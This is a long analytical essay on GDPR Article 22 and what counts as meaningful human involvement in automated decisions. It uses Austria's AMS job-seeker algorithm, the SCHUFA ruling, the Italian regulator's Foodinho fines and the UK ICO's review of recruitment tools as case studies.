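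The group a job-seeker was placed in affected what help they could get. Those with medium chances of finding work were eligible for every kind of support, while those with low chances could use 90–95% of the measures but not the expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

An internal guideline told advisers to treat the result as a starting point, discuss it with the job-seeker and then choose the group themselves. If the job-seeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record this in the support agreement. The conversation was important because the software did not take into account motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

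Suppose the software puts a 52-year-old bookkeeper with back trouble in the low group. Her adviser may learn that a former employer would rehire her if she had one more qualification, but that the course for it is closed to the low group. The adviser has the authority to move her out of the low group, but the courts disagreed about whether that authority was enough.

### The ban and the first reversal

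The authority issued its ban on 16 August 2020, to take effect on 1 January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. Its main objection was the missing legal basis, but it also saw a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions. It conceded that the guideline left the final decision to advisers, but gave this little weight. In its view, internal instructions did not bind the AMS and were not open to review, and some advisers might still rely on the software alone.

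In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban because it considered the AMS's own statute a sufficient legal basis for processing the data. The court also found no breach of Article 22, relying on the same instructions. It pointed out that the guideline was binding throughout the AMS and expressly required advisers to discuss the calculated chances and make the final decision. The AMS had also issued working instructions and trained its staff. Given such clear rules, the court saw no reason to assume that the decisions were fully automated.

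The authority had also argued that the AMS had shortened its consultations and that advisers might therefore routinely adopt the calculated value. The Federal Administrative Court did not examine how long consultations took. It said it had to decide only whether the processing itself was lawful, not whether the AMS made sure its staff used the system properly.

This distinction does not work well for Article 22. Whether a decision is solely automated depends partly on what staff do, so a court that disregards their conduct can assess only the intended procedure.

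### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

The authority appealed, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the Court of Justice of the EU to decide a German case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to banks. The bank then decides whether to lend, so SCHUFA could be seen as only preparing the decision.

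The Court of Justice rejected that view on 7 December 2023. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, which SCHUFA's software did automatically. They found the effect significant because the bank drew strongly on the score. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The score was therefore itself an automated decision, even though the bank made the final decision.

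The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. People are entitled to an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines focus on the reviewer's authority, competence and use of the relevant data. After the *SCHUFA* judgment, an inspector must also find out how far the score determined the outcome. A bank employee may have full authority to approve a loan, but that authority does little for applicants with poor scores if she refuses nearly all of them.

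Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, points out that nobody can answer this question unless organisations disclose how a score influences the people who receive it. In her view, the Court of Justice was able to find that the bank relied strongly on the score because the bank was open about its refusals. Without that openness, applicants and judges would find it very hard to establish a breach.

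Lawyers also disagree about how broadly the judgment applies. Pels Rijcken, the law firm that advises the Dutch state, concluded in March 2024 that using a profile to select someone for an extra check is probably itself a solely automated decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gave more permissive advice seven months later, and Çapkurt finds parts of that advice difficult to reconcile with the article.

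### The supreme court asks for facts

Two weeks after *SCHUFA*, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the Federal Administrative Court's ruling. It rejected the data protection authority's main objection, accepting that existing law gave the AMS a sufficient basis for processing the data. But it treated Article 22 as a separate question and found that the lower court had applied the wrong test to it.

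The advisers' right to make the final decision did not settle the matter, because the banks had that right too. The judges said the instructions and training might justify the assumption that advisers did not choose a group *exclusively* on the basis of AMAS, which was the old question. The new question was whether AMAS was *decisive*, and this documentary evidence did not rule that out.

The Austrian case arguably lacks the gap in legal protection that worried the Court of Justice in *SCHUFA*. The AMS both calculates the value and employs the adviser, so a job-seeker can ask it to explain the software. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the *SCHUFA* test without discussing this difference.

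But the court could not finish applying the test, because the lower court had not established how advisers would use AMAS, which other factors they would consider or how much weight they would give them. It sent the case back and required an oral hearing at which both sides could present further facts. Those facts mattered because, if AMAS was an automated decision, the AMS needed legislation that permitted it and protected job-seekers. The judges found no such provision in the AMS's own statute, but left open whether another legal basis existed.

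### The 2025 ruling

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided in favour of the AMS. It held that advisers were authorised, and even obliged, to depart from the calculated value in individual cases, and that their involvement was substantive, as PPC Land reports. This time the judges considered much more than the guideline and the training:

| Safeguard | What it can show |
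|---|---|
| A personal interview before every assessment | Advisers had an opportunity to learn things the software did not know |
| Training on what the software missed, such as debts and detailed qualifications | Advisers had heard about its limits |
| An explanation of each classification, and a colleague who could check its plausibility | Advisers could question a result |
| A block that stopped the software from overwriting corrections | A correction lasted |
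| Monitoring of how advisers changed values | Managers could notice routine acceptance |
| Ombudsmen for complaints | Job-seekers could object to someone other than their adviser |

These are better safeguards than a training certificate, and an inspector could test the block on overwriting in a few minutes. Monitoring is the most useful because it produces operating records. The AMS wanted to be able to step in when advisers departed from the algorithm too rarely. This was a better purpose than that of the logging in the Polish employment offices, where staff feared punishment for departing from the algorithm.

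But PPC Land's account gives no figure for how often advisers changed a value, although the AMS had been running a pilot since the end of 2018. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The Federal Administrative Court replied that, given the clear instructions and the controls, nothing indicated that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive. On this account, the court counted the existence of the monitoring in the AMS's favour without requiring anyone to present its results.

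The results may no longer have existed. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all data related to AMAS after the ban and that the project is over. If the deletion included the pilot's logs, nobody could have calculated a change rate for the new hearing.

The ruling may not settle the law. The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

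### How to measure strong reliance

Neither the Court of Justice nor the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong. The nearest thing to a benchmark is the finding in *SCHUFA* that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. For AMAS, the equivalent figure would be the share of people placed in the low group by the software whom advisers left there.

An overall change rate can conceal that figure. Suppose advisers see 1,000 job-seekers and change 100 of the software's classifications:

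| Group chosen by the software | Job-seekers | Moved by advisers | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 40 | 13% |
| Medium | 550 | 58 | 11% |
| Low | 150 | 2 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A manager could truthfully report that advisers correct one result in ten overall, even though 148 of the 150 people in the low group stay there and lose access to the expensive training. For people in that group, the software's result is about as decisive as a poor score was for SCHUFA's applicants.

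Agreement alone does not prove that advisers rely on the software, since they might have chosen the same group without it. The AMS could test this by running a version of the recruiter trial with 100 cases, hiding the calculated value from half of the advisers. Suppose the advisers who do not see the value choose the software's group in 70 cases, and those who do see it choose that group in 95. Seeing the value would then have changed the outcome in at least 25 cases and reduced disagreements with the software from 30 to 5.

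This comparison measures influence rather than accuracy, so the AMS would not need to know who really found work. That makes it easier to run than a test with planted errors. Good results on either influence or accuracy do not guarantee good results on the other, because advisers may rely heavily on a value that is usually right.

The logs can provide similar evidence without an experiment. Suppose the algorithm assigns everyone with a calculated chance below 25% to the low group. People at 24% and 26% are practically alike, so advisers who judge independently should place similar shares of both in that group. If they place 95% of the people at 24% there but only 3% of those at 26%, they are following the algorithm's label.

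To find out whether advisers consider anything else, an inspector could read 50 files from the low group and look for facts outside the software's ten items, such as the bookkeeper's offer from her former employer. She should then check whether those facts ever changed the result. The note "chances discussed with client" in all 50 files would be weak evidence that anyone had discussed them.

The inspector could have used the same records to test the authority's argument about time pressure. If advisers had changed, say, 12% of values in 40-minute meetings but 2% in 15-minute ones, short meetings would probably have been part of the problem. The inspector would have had to compare similar cases, because advisers may set aside more time for complicated ones.

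Disagreements also help show whether oversight works. If an adviser must write a justification to change a value but can accept it with one click, a tired adviser has a reason to accept it. Because the guideline required advisers to record a job-seeker's dissent, the AMS could also have counted how often dissent led to a different group. If job-seekers objected 60 times and advisers never moved anyone, the objections might all have been unfounded, but an inspector should read some of the files before concluding that.

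Reliance is much easier to prove when no adviser is involved. In September 2025, the Austrian authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870 in a case where an energy supplier had automatically rejected a customer solely because of a credit assessment, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. AMAS was harder to judge because advisers met the job-seekers.

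### The case for trusting instructions and training

The opposing view is that formal discretion and proper training should be enough unless someone shows misuse. The Federal Administrative Court took nearly this position in 2020, and its 2025 finding that nothing indicated decisive reliance on the algorithm has a similar effect.

There are good reasons to accept instructions and training as evidence. An organisation has no records of regular use until that use begins, so a regulator that insists on them could block any new system. Public employees normally have to follow binding instructions, and it seems unfair to assume that they won't. Advisers will also often agree with a useful tool. If frequent agreement were enough to make a tool's output an automated decision, the most accurate tools would be the most likely to need special legislation.

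This view is weak because it requires proof from people who cannot obtain it. The bookkeeper knows that she is in the low group, but she doesn't know how many others the software put there or how many of them an adviser moved. The AMS can count both. A presumption in the AMS's favour is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR's accountability principle.

Looking for "misuse" is also a mistake, because an adviser can rely strongly on the software without breaking any rule. With fifteen minutes per client, she may usually accept the calculated value even though she has attended the training and believes that she is exercising her own judgement. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AMS algorithm*, which summarises a study of the system, recommends new skills for advisers but also rights of access and objection for the people affected.

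Instructions and training are reasonable evidence for starting a pilot, when little else exists, but they are much less convincing once the pilot has produced records. By August 2020 the AMS had been piloting AMAS for more than a year and a half. Before the AMS deleted the data, the authority could have asked how often staff changed the algorithm's result for people in the low group, broken down by office and length of consultation.

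## Italy's inspections of the delivery company Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, examined the systems of Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery group Glovo, at the company's office, and fined the company in 2021 and again in 2024. Both times, Foodinho maintained that it took no fully automated decisions of the kind Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The inspectors could compare that defence with riders' scores, account records and messages between staff, whereas the Austrian court apparently accepted the AMS's monitoring without seeing any results.

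### How the software managed riders

Foodinho's riders book shifts in an app and receive delivery orders during them. The company limits the places in each shift, and riders with a higher "excellence score" see the calendar first. At the time of the first inspection, a second round of booking opened the remaining places to everyone. A rider with a low score might find Saturday evening already full, so the score affected how much he could earn.

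The table shows how the score's components changed between the inspections described in Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) and *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024).

| Component | Italy, July 2019 | Florence, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customers' feedback | 15% | 33% |
| Work in the busiest hours | 35% | 17% |
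| Productivity, such as accepting orders within 30 seconds | 35% | – |
| Feedback from shops and restaurants | 5% | – |
| Missed shifts | – | 5% |

By 2023 the software also rescaled each result against those of all the other riders in the city:

rescaled score = 5 × (rider's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

If scores in a city run from 4 to 5, a rider with 4.2 ends up with 1 out of 5. If the lowest score is 2 instead, the same 4.2 becomes about 3.7. A rider's score can therefore fall even though his work has not changed, and an employee who looks only at the rider's file will not find out why.

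A separate algorithm assigned each order, usually to the rider nearest the pick-up point, but factors such as the rider's vehicle, phone battery level and cash on hand also affected the choice. Foodinho could set some local parameters but could not change the algorithm, which the parent company controlled.

The company described two ways of shutting a rider out. A block begins with an automatic message, for example because a document has expired or the rider has to deposit cash he has collected from customers. Once he has dealt with the problem, an employee checks his documents and reactivates the account. A deactivation begins with an email alleging fraud or other misuse, and the company suspends the account while it waits for an answer. Staff assess the rider's explanation if he replies within six days; otherwise, a second email tells him that the account is closed.

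On this description, an employee considers the rider's explanation only if the rider sends it in time. In other cases, someone may still have to press a button to put the decision into effect, but that is much weaker involvement.

### Setting the parameters is not reviewing the decision

In the first case, Foodinho argued that the scoring was not solely automated because people had chosen the parameters and adjusted them to local needs. Garante Privacy rejected this argument. Somebody has to set the parameters of any algorithm, so by Foodinho's reasoning hardly any decision would be solely automated. A manager who decides how much a late check-in should count has not considered whether a particular rider should lose a shift.

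During the inspection, Foodinho said that the scoring was "generally automated" but that staff could step in, for instance when a rider complained about negative feedback. The authority replied that this applied to only one of the many pieces of data in the score. Foodinho also pointed to the places that riders could book regardless of score, but it did not say how many there were, and the authority found that they did not substantially change how the system worked.

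As a fallback, Foodinho relied on the contract exception in Article 22. Under that exception, riders still have the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, and the company said that its help chat, email address and service desks provided for this. LexBlog's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* (2021) reports that the authority nevertheless found a breach of Article 22(3), which contains these safeguards.

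The help chat was poor evidence partly because of what Foodinho told riders in its privacy notice. The company mentioned their rights under Articles 12 to 22 in general terms but did not explain the rights in Article 22. It also stated that it took no automated decisions and created no profiles. A rider who believed this had no reason to ask an employee to review an automated decision.

### Checking claims against the systems

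The first inspection took place over two days in July 2019. Inspectors examined Admin (the system for managing riders and orders), Kustomer (which held emails and chats with riders) and the spreadsheet of scores. They kept screenshots, so the authority could later compare the company's written defence with what was on screen during the inspection.

One of the most useful comparisons concerned access to data, not the score. Foodinho claimed that only senior staff could see the data of riders in other countries. When the inspectors logged in as an ordinary operations employee, the opening page gave them access to riders' data everywhere Glovo operated. An inspector can check a claim about reviewers' authority in the same way, by logging in as a reviewer and trying to change a score.

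The authority also recalculated the workload figure that Foodinho had used to justify giving more than 600 employees full access. Foodinho said that each employee might have to help over 30 riders at once, a figure it got by dividing all 18,684 registered riders by the number of employees. But in every month of 2019 for which the company supplied figures, fewer than 5,000 riders made a delivery. That lowers the ratio to about 8 riders per employee, and only some of those riders would be working in any one shift. Foodinho's error made staff look busier than they were. A company defending its human oversight would be tempted to make them look less busy, by counting employees who never review anything.

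Foodinho said that it explained its data processing to riders during their induction, and offered a training calendar as proof. The calendar was an undated weekly timetable with entries such as "Welcome Glovo" and "On job training". The authority found nothing in it about the information riders had supposedly received. The calendar is weaker evidence than the training certificates in other cases because it does not show who attended.

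Foodinho had not carried out a data protection impact assessment either. It submitted an undated, unsigned preliminary risk document that did not mention automated processing or profiling. The section on measures to reduce risk contained only "N/A". An authority can find gaps like these by reading documents, but the Italian authority needed the inspection to establish that the company was running an automated scoring system that the document should have covered.

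### The message to a dead rider

The second case began after Sebastian Galassi, a rider, had a fatal road accident while making a delivery in Florence on 1 October 2022. Two days later, the system sent his account a message that Foodinho had deactivated it because he had not complied with the terms and conditions. After press reports, the authority sent a specialist unit of Italy's financial police to the company.

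Foodinho said that an employee had deactivated the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the message had gone out because of human error. The first part was true, so in a narrow sense people had made the decision. Messages on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, showed that an operations manager had told an employee to disable the account at 9:01 on 3 October, and that the employee had confirmed the instruction.

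The second part was wrong. The company's own descriptions showed that the system sent a standard message whenever an account changed status, whatever the reason. The employee had to choose a reason from a menu that did not include death, so he chose "other". He told the inspectors that he did not know how the system generated the email, because the parent company handled that. Garante Privacy concluded that the problem came from the system's configuration and affected all riders.

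The manager had also written that they should do "as for the others". The authority took this as a sign that the company had already followed the same procedure in similar cases. Foodinho provided only part of the conversation, so the authority could not say how many such cases there had been. But even this fragment was better evidence than a written procedure, since the manager wrote it to get a task done and not to persuade a regulator.

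The usual questions about authority and competence would miss the problem in this case. The employee had the authority to disable the account and a good reason to do it, but he did not know that his click would also send the rider a standard message accusing them of breaking the rules. The message also implied that the decision was final, although riders could ask for reactivation. An auditor should therefore follow a decision through to the message the person receives.

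### Counting the decisions

During an inspection in February 2023, a company analyst searched the platform and found 6,369 deactivated accounts and 53,861 blocked accounts for 2022, an average of about 17 deactivations and 148 blocks a day. Foodinho had reported 36,545 riders with at least one delivery since January 2022, so the blocks must include inactive accounts or repeated blocks of the same account.

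These figures mattered because Foodinho relied on an expert report to show that people took part in deactivations. The company had to concede that the inspectors had found a higher average number of deactivations than the expert had considered. It argued that the amount of human intervention might be as high or higher. This is possible if the company had enough staff, but the report could not establish it. For example, two employees might have time to spend an hour on each of 6 cases a day, but not on each of 17.

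To judge whether the reviews were any good, an inspector would need to know how many riders replied to the first email and how many of them got their accounts back, not just the number of deactivations. She could also compare the time of each rider's reply with the time of the closing email, to see whether anyone had time to read the reply.

The expert report also counted human interventions in the scoring system, especially decisions to add places to a shift, and Foodinho called this "significant" supervision. If a manager opens ten more places for Saturday evening, some riders with low scores will get work, but the manager has not checked whether any of those scores is correct. The number of such interventions therefore provides almost no evidence about the oversight of individual decisions.

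Inspectors also found "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" among the possible reasons for blocking a rider. Foodinho said these were standard options in Glovo's software that it did not use in Italy, and it removed them in February 2024. Counting the blocks recorded under each reason would test the company's explanation better than the list of options, which shows only what staff could select.

Technical inspection can also support a company's account. In July 2023 the inspectors noticed the app exchanging a "rating" with Glovo's servers alongside the excellence score. Foodinho first said it did not know what the value meant, and later said it was left over from an older version and fixed at 4.5 for every rider. The inspectors queried the server and got 4.5. They also found a database table of ratings calculated from real feedback, including ratings for riders in Italy. Foodinho said it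 used the table only in countries with a different business model. The query supported the claim about the fixed value but could not prove that nobody used the table.

Outsiders can gather some of this evidence. Campaigners analysed the data that the Glovo app sent from riders' phones, and EDRi's *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights* reports that the authority's investigation confirmed what they found. This kind of analysis can show what an app transmits, but not how an employee reviewed a rider's reply, because the records of that review are inside the company.

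### Fines, appeal and orders

The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021. According to Giustizia Insieme's *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*, the authority based the amount on the most serious infringement, the breach of the GDPR's general principles in Article 5. The amount therefore does not show how seriously the authority viewed the lack of human safeguards. A Milan court annulled the decision in April 2022, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho did not return the case to the lower court, and the authority's decision became final.

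In the second case, Foodinho argued that Garante Privacy was punishing it twice for the same thing and that Spain's authority should have handled the matter. Garante Privacy rejected both objections because the new inspections covered a later period and Foodinho itself was responsible for its riders' data. Foodinho again denied making automated decisions, but the authority found that this conflicted with the evidence on shifts, orders and blocked accounts. QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that the authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders and banned further use of facial recognition data. Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* again lists Article 22(3) among the legal grounds.

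The authority's orders required more than better paperwork. In 2021 it ordered Foodinho to verify that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate (Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021*, 2021). In a parallel case, it ordered Deliveroo, another delivery company, to check periodically that its algorithms' results were correct and accurate (A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies*). In 2024 it also ordered Foodinho to prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback (Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*, 2024).

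To do such checks properly, a company needs operating records and some measure of what the right result would have been. Suppose customers give a thumbs-down to 4% of deliveries by riders with Italian names and 8% of equally punctual deliveries by riders with foreign names. With feedback making up a third of the score, the riders with foreign names would get worse access to shifts. An employee who handles one complaint at a time would be unlikely to notice the pattern, because each negative rating looks plausible by itself.

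This evidence is about how well the algorithm performs, however, and reviewers can be careless even when the algorithm is accurate. To test the staff who handle deactivations, Foodinho could give them old cases in which it later found that the rider had done nothing wrong. A promising source is its facial recognition checks, which it suspended in 2022 because faults in the app registered as failed attempts and could lead to unjustified blocks. Staff who properly reviewed such a block should have reinstated the rider and reported the fault.

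## The UK regulator's review of automated recruitment

When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, examined hiring software, it relied on what employers volunteered to show it, whereas the Italian inspectors could search Foodinho's systems themselves. The ICO still concluded that the software was probably rejecting many applicants whom employers believed their managers had rejected.

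### The law since February 2026

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, known as the UK GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the change took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules apply if such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, as rejecting a job applicant normally does. Previously, an employer needed one of the three exceptions that still apply in the EU. Now it generally needs only an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and the four safeguards in Article 22C. It must give the applicant information about the decision, let her comment on it, have a person review it if she asks, and let her contest it.

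Conditions much like the old exceptions still apply if an automated decision relies even partly on special category data, such as data about health or ethnicity. An organisation also cannot base automated decisions on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that the law approves in advance. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's summary of the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

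Under the reform, a UK employer that cannot prove human involvement has usually failed to provide safeguards, which it can start providing, whereas in the EU the decision itself may be unlawful. The UK employer therefore has less reason to exaggerate what its managers do. In *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), DLA Piper calls meaningful involvement a high bar for organisations with large numbers of applications, and expects many employers to accept that their decisions are automated. Those employers must then explain the automated decision to each rejected applicant and have someone ready to reconsider it.

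### What employers offered as proof

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on evidence gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Key findings* chapter reports that employers used automated tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduates or school leavers with little on their CVs. They typically used the software before an applicant had spoken to anyone. It scored CVs and written answers, assessed applicants through games or psychometric tests, or predicted personality types from what applicants said in video interviews.

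Most employers told the ICO that the tools only supported decisions made by people. Hiring managers looked at "fit" scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected the candidates for the next stage by hand. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the central chapter of its report, the ICO explains that this was not enough because employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers assessed the candidates at the top of the list, but either approved the rejection of those at the bottom without scrutiny or did not intervene at all.

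The employers' description may well have been accurate, since managers did use the dashboard and click on names. But it mainly described how applicants got through to the next stage. A manager could formally approve the rejection of an applicant with a low score without reading anything she had written.

Managers and psychologists help to design the scoring. Like the Italian authority in the Foodinho case, the ICO did not accept this as involvement in individual decisions, because the design work happens long before anyone applies.

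Some employers had not completed a full data protection impact assessment before they started using the tools, and many of the assessments the ICO read did not meet the legal minimum. Privacy notices often described the tools only in general terms or referred candidates to another company's policy. Many employers had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, but they had not set up the specific safeguards the law requires for automated decisions because they did not think they were making any.

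### Red, amber and green candidates

In the ICO's main case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green and gives the hiring manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the rejections of the red candidates are solely automated.

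In the contrasting example, the human involvement counts as meaningful. A tool ranks candidates on their answers to interview questions. A recruiter reviews every score, profile and set of answers, can also consult other material such as CVs, and decides whether each person progresses.

Both people can reject or advance any candidate, and both make the final click, but they differ in whose applications they read. Training records and role descriptions could be identical in the two cases, so an employer needs operating records to show that its process resembles the second example.

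The ICO gives another example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Suppose 1,000 applicants do not meet the basic requirements and the tool scores the other 9,000. The company's log might then look like this:

| Label | Candidates | Applications that managers opened | Time needed to read all of them at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1,000 | 980 | 50 hours |
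| Amber | 3,000 | 900 | 150 hours |
| Red | 5,000 | 60 | 250 hours |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,940 | 450 hours |

The company could truthfully say that its managers had opened almost 2,000 applications, but they opened 98% of the green ones and about 1% of the red ones. If they rejected every red candidate, they rejected at least 4,940 people without anyone looking at their answers. Even without the log, an inspector might suspect this if the company had set aside only 100 hours for reviewing applications, because managers could not have read all 9,000 with any care in that time.

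An employer might fairly object that recruiters with 10,000 paper CVs never spent three minutes on each one either. A fast decision is not necessarily an automated one. A recruiter who spends ten seconds on a CV and notices that the applicant has no relevant experience has made a judgement, perhaps a poor one, whereas a manager who spends that time confirming that the label is red has accepted the software's rating. The log therefore has to show whether the manager opened the application as well as how long the decision took.

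Companies buy these tools to reduce human work, and the ICO does not deny that its standard conflicts with that purpose. It says employers must either arrange meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, or accept that they are automating decisions and apply the safeguards. It also expects developers to reconsider how they design and market the tools.

An employer that involves people in hiring decisions must do so consistently for all candidates at the same stage. It would therefore be hard to justify treating the red rejections as automated decisions and the green selections as human ones within one stage. A clearer arrangement would have two stages. In the first, the software would openly reject people, with safeguards for all of them. A recruiter would then read every remaining application in the second.

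#### Questions that reject people automatically

Employers do not need to involve a person or apply the safeguards for every automatic rejection. Many employers begin with yes-or-no questions, which recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. In the ICO's view, software that rejects applicants based on their answers does not make a decision in the legal sense, because it applies a rule that a person has already set and does not evaluate the applicant.

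The ICO's reasoning for this exception would not cover a rule that the software rejects everyone who scores below 60, even if the employer argued that a person chose the number, because the score comes from an evaluation of the applicant. The ICO's draft guidance gives a comparable example of a decision, in which a lettings platform analyses someone's rental history and behaviour and then automatically allows or blocks a lease. An inspector should therefore find out how the software arrives at the fact that triggers a rejection, rather than rely on the employer's statement that it applies fixed criteria.

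### What a voluntary review can establish

The ICO states that its findings come from "voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation", and it names no employers or tools. It looked at how employers organised the process, not at the results, so the review contains no evidence of how many good candidates a manager misses by ignoring the red applications.

The chapter on human involvement uses words such as "most" and "frequently" without giving numbers. Even exact numbers would be weak evidence about the whole country. If 20 of 30 randomly chosen employers had lacked meaningful involvement, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 81%, and the employers in the review were not chosen at random. Companies that agree to talk to a regulator may be unusually confident that they comply, in which case the national picture is probably worse. But the ICO had set out to scrutinise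 major employers, which receive more applications than most and have more reason to skip some.

The review is better evidence for the narrower conclusion that an employer's sincere belief in its own human oversight is unreliable. The employers had little reason to invent the habits the ICO noticed, since those habits counted against them. They might have been less open with an inspector who could soon fine them.

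The ICO could have demanded more. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, a template, refers to the ICO's power under the Data Protection Act 2018 to carry out compulsory audits as well as audits by consent. Its earlier audits of recruitment tools were consensual, and its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* covers the companies that develop and provide the tools, not the employers that use them. A compulsory audit of even three or four large employers could produce the access logs needed to measure the problem.

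So far, the ICO has mostly used persuasion. Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026) reports that the ICO wrote to 16 organisations it thought were probably breaking the rules, and that they committed to following its recommendations. Only later records could show whether their managers now read the red applications. EU authorities may collect some of this evidence first, because the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

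### The draft guidance on human involvement

On the day it published the review, the ICO also published draft guidance for all sectors. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, the person involved should assess the decision when their assessment can still affect the outcome. They should be able to influence the result and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, and should consider the relevant data and factors.

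Most of this resembles the European guidelines of 2018, but the draft is more explicit about timing and coverage. The organisation "must" ensure that a person steps in before it applies the decision and while they can still change it. Reviewers should meet the criteria every time they make a decision about someone. The ICO's older guidance on AI, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, already required meaningful human involvement in every decision that an organisation wanted to treat as not solely automated.

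Under the draft, therefore, checking a sample of decisions does not count as human involvement in the rest. Suppose an experienced recruiter rereads 500 of the 5,000 red applications, chosen at random, and agrees with every rejection. The share of wrong rejections is then probably below about 0.6%, which is good evidence that the software performs well. But the other 4,500 applicants still received solely automated decisions, so the employer owes them the safeguards.

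The ICO accepts oversight by a recruiter who reads everything, but does not ask how often she notices a wrong score. Her employer could therefore have good records of her involvement but no evidence that it helped the applicants.

In another of the draft's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, which is a fairly low standard, although the example does not specify whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation. A manager who only confirms that the system recorded the late arrivals has not considered whether a warning is fair, unlike the reviewer in the Dutch authority's dentist example.

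Organisations "should" also keep a record of how the person was involved. The draft does not prescribe its contents, but in a dispute, a log of what the reviewer opened and changed would be much more useful than a box marked "reviewed by a human".

#### Review after the decision

If an employer chooses the safeguards, its evidence will come from what happens after a decision takes effect. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens before that point, from human *intervention*, which an applicant can request afterwards. The Dutch authority uses "intervention" for both.

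The reviewer who intervenes needs much the same authority and training, and must consider any new information from the applicant. The employer should record how the reviewer reviewed the case and monitor the results of all such reviews. The draft suggests that the system may have a problem if reviewers regularly change decisions after a challenge.

The share of decisions reversed on review is ambiguous evidence, even when it is zero. Suppose 40 of 5,000 rejected applicants ask for a review and the reviewer reverses 16 of the decisions. That 40% reversal rate is a good reason to examine the tool, but it does not mean that 2,000 of the rejections were wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review.

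A successful challenge may also come too late to help the applicant. An employer must respond within a month, or up to three if the request is complex. By then it may have filled all 100 jobs, and the applicant might get little more than an apology. An inspector should therefore ask what happened to the 16 people whose rejections the reviewer reversed.

#### Final guidance and the statutory code

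The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. The guidance's opening page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), still described it as a draft in June, and lawyers were waiting for the final version in August. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gave summer as the expected publication date, and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* gave a date later in the year. The criteria above are therefore provisional, though the ICO presents them as clarifying its existing position on human involvement.

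Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the guidance will inform. Before the regulations took effect, Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) expected the code to be published in 2026, but according to Mondaq it is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and the ICO will have to consider it when enforcing the law. If the code specifies what a record of human involvement should contain, an employer whose only record is a ticked box will find its position much harder to defend.

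### What the ICO's auditors look for

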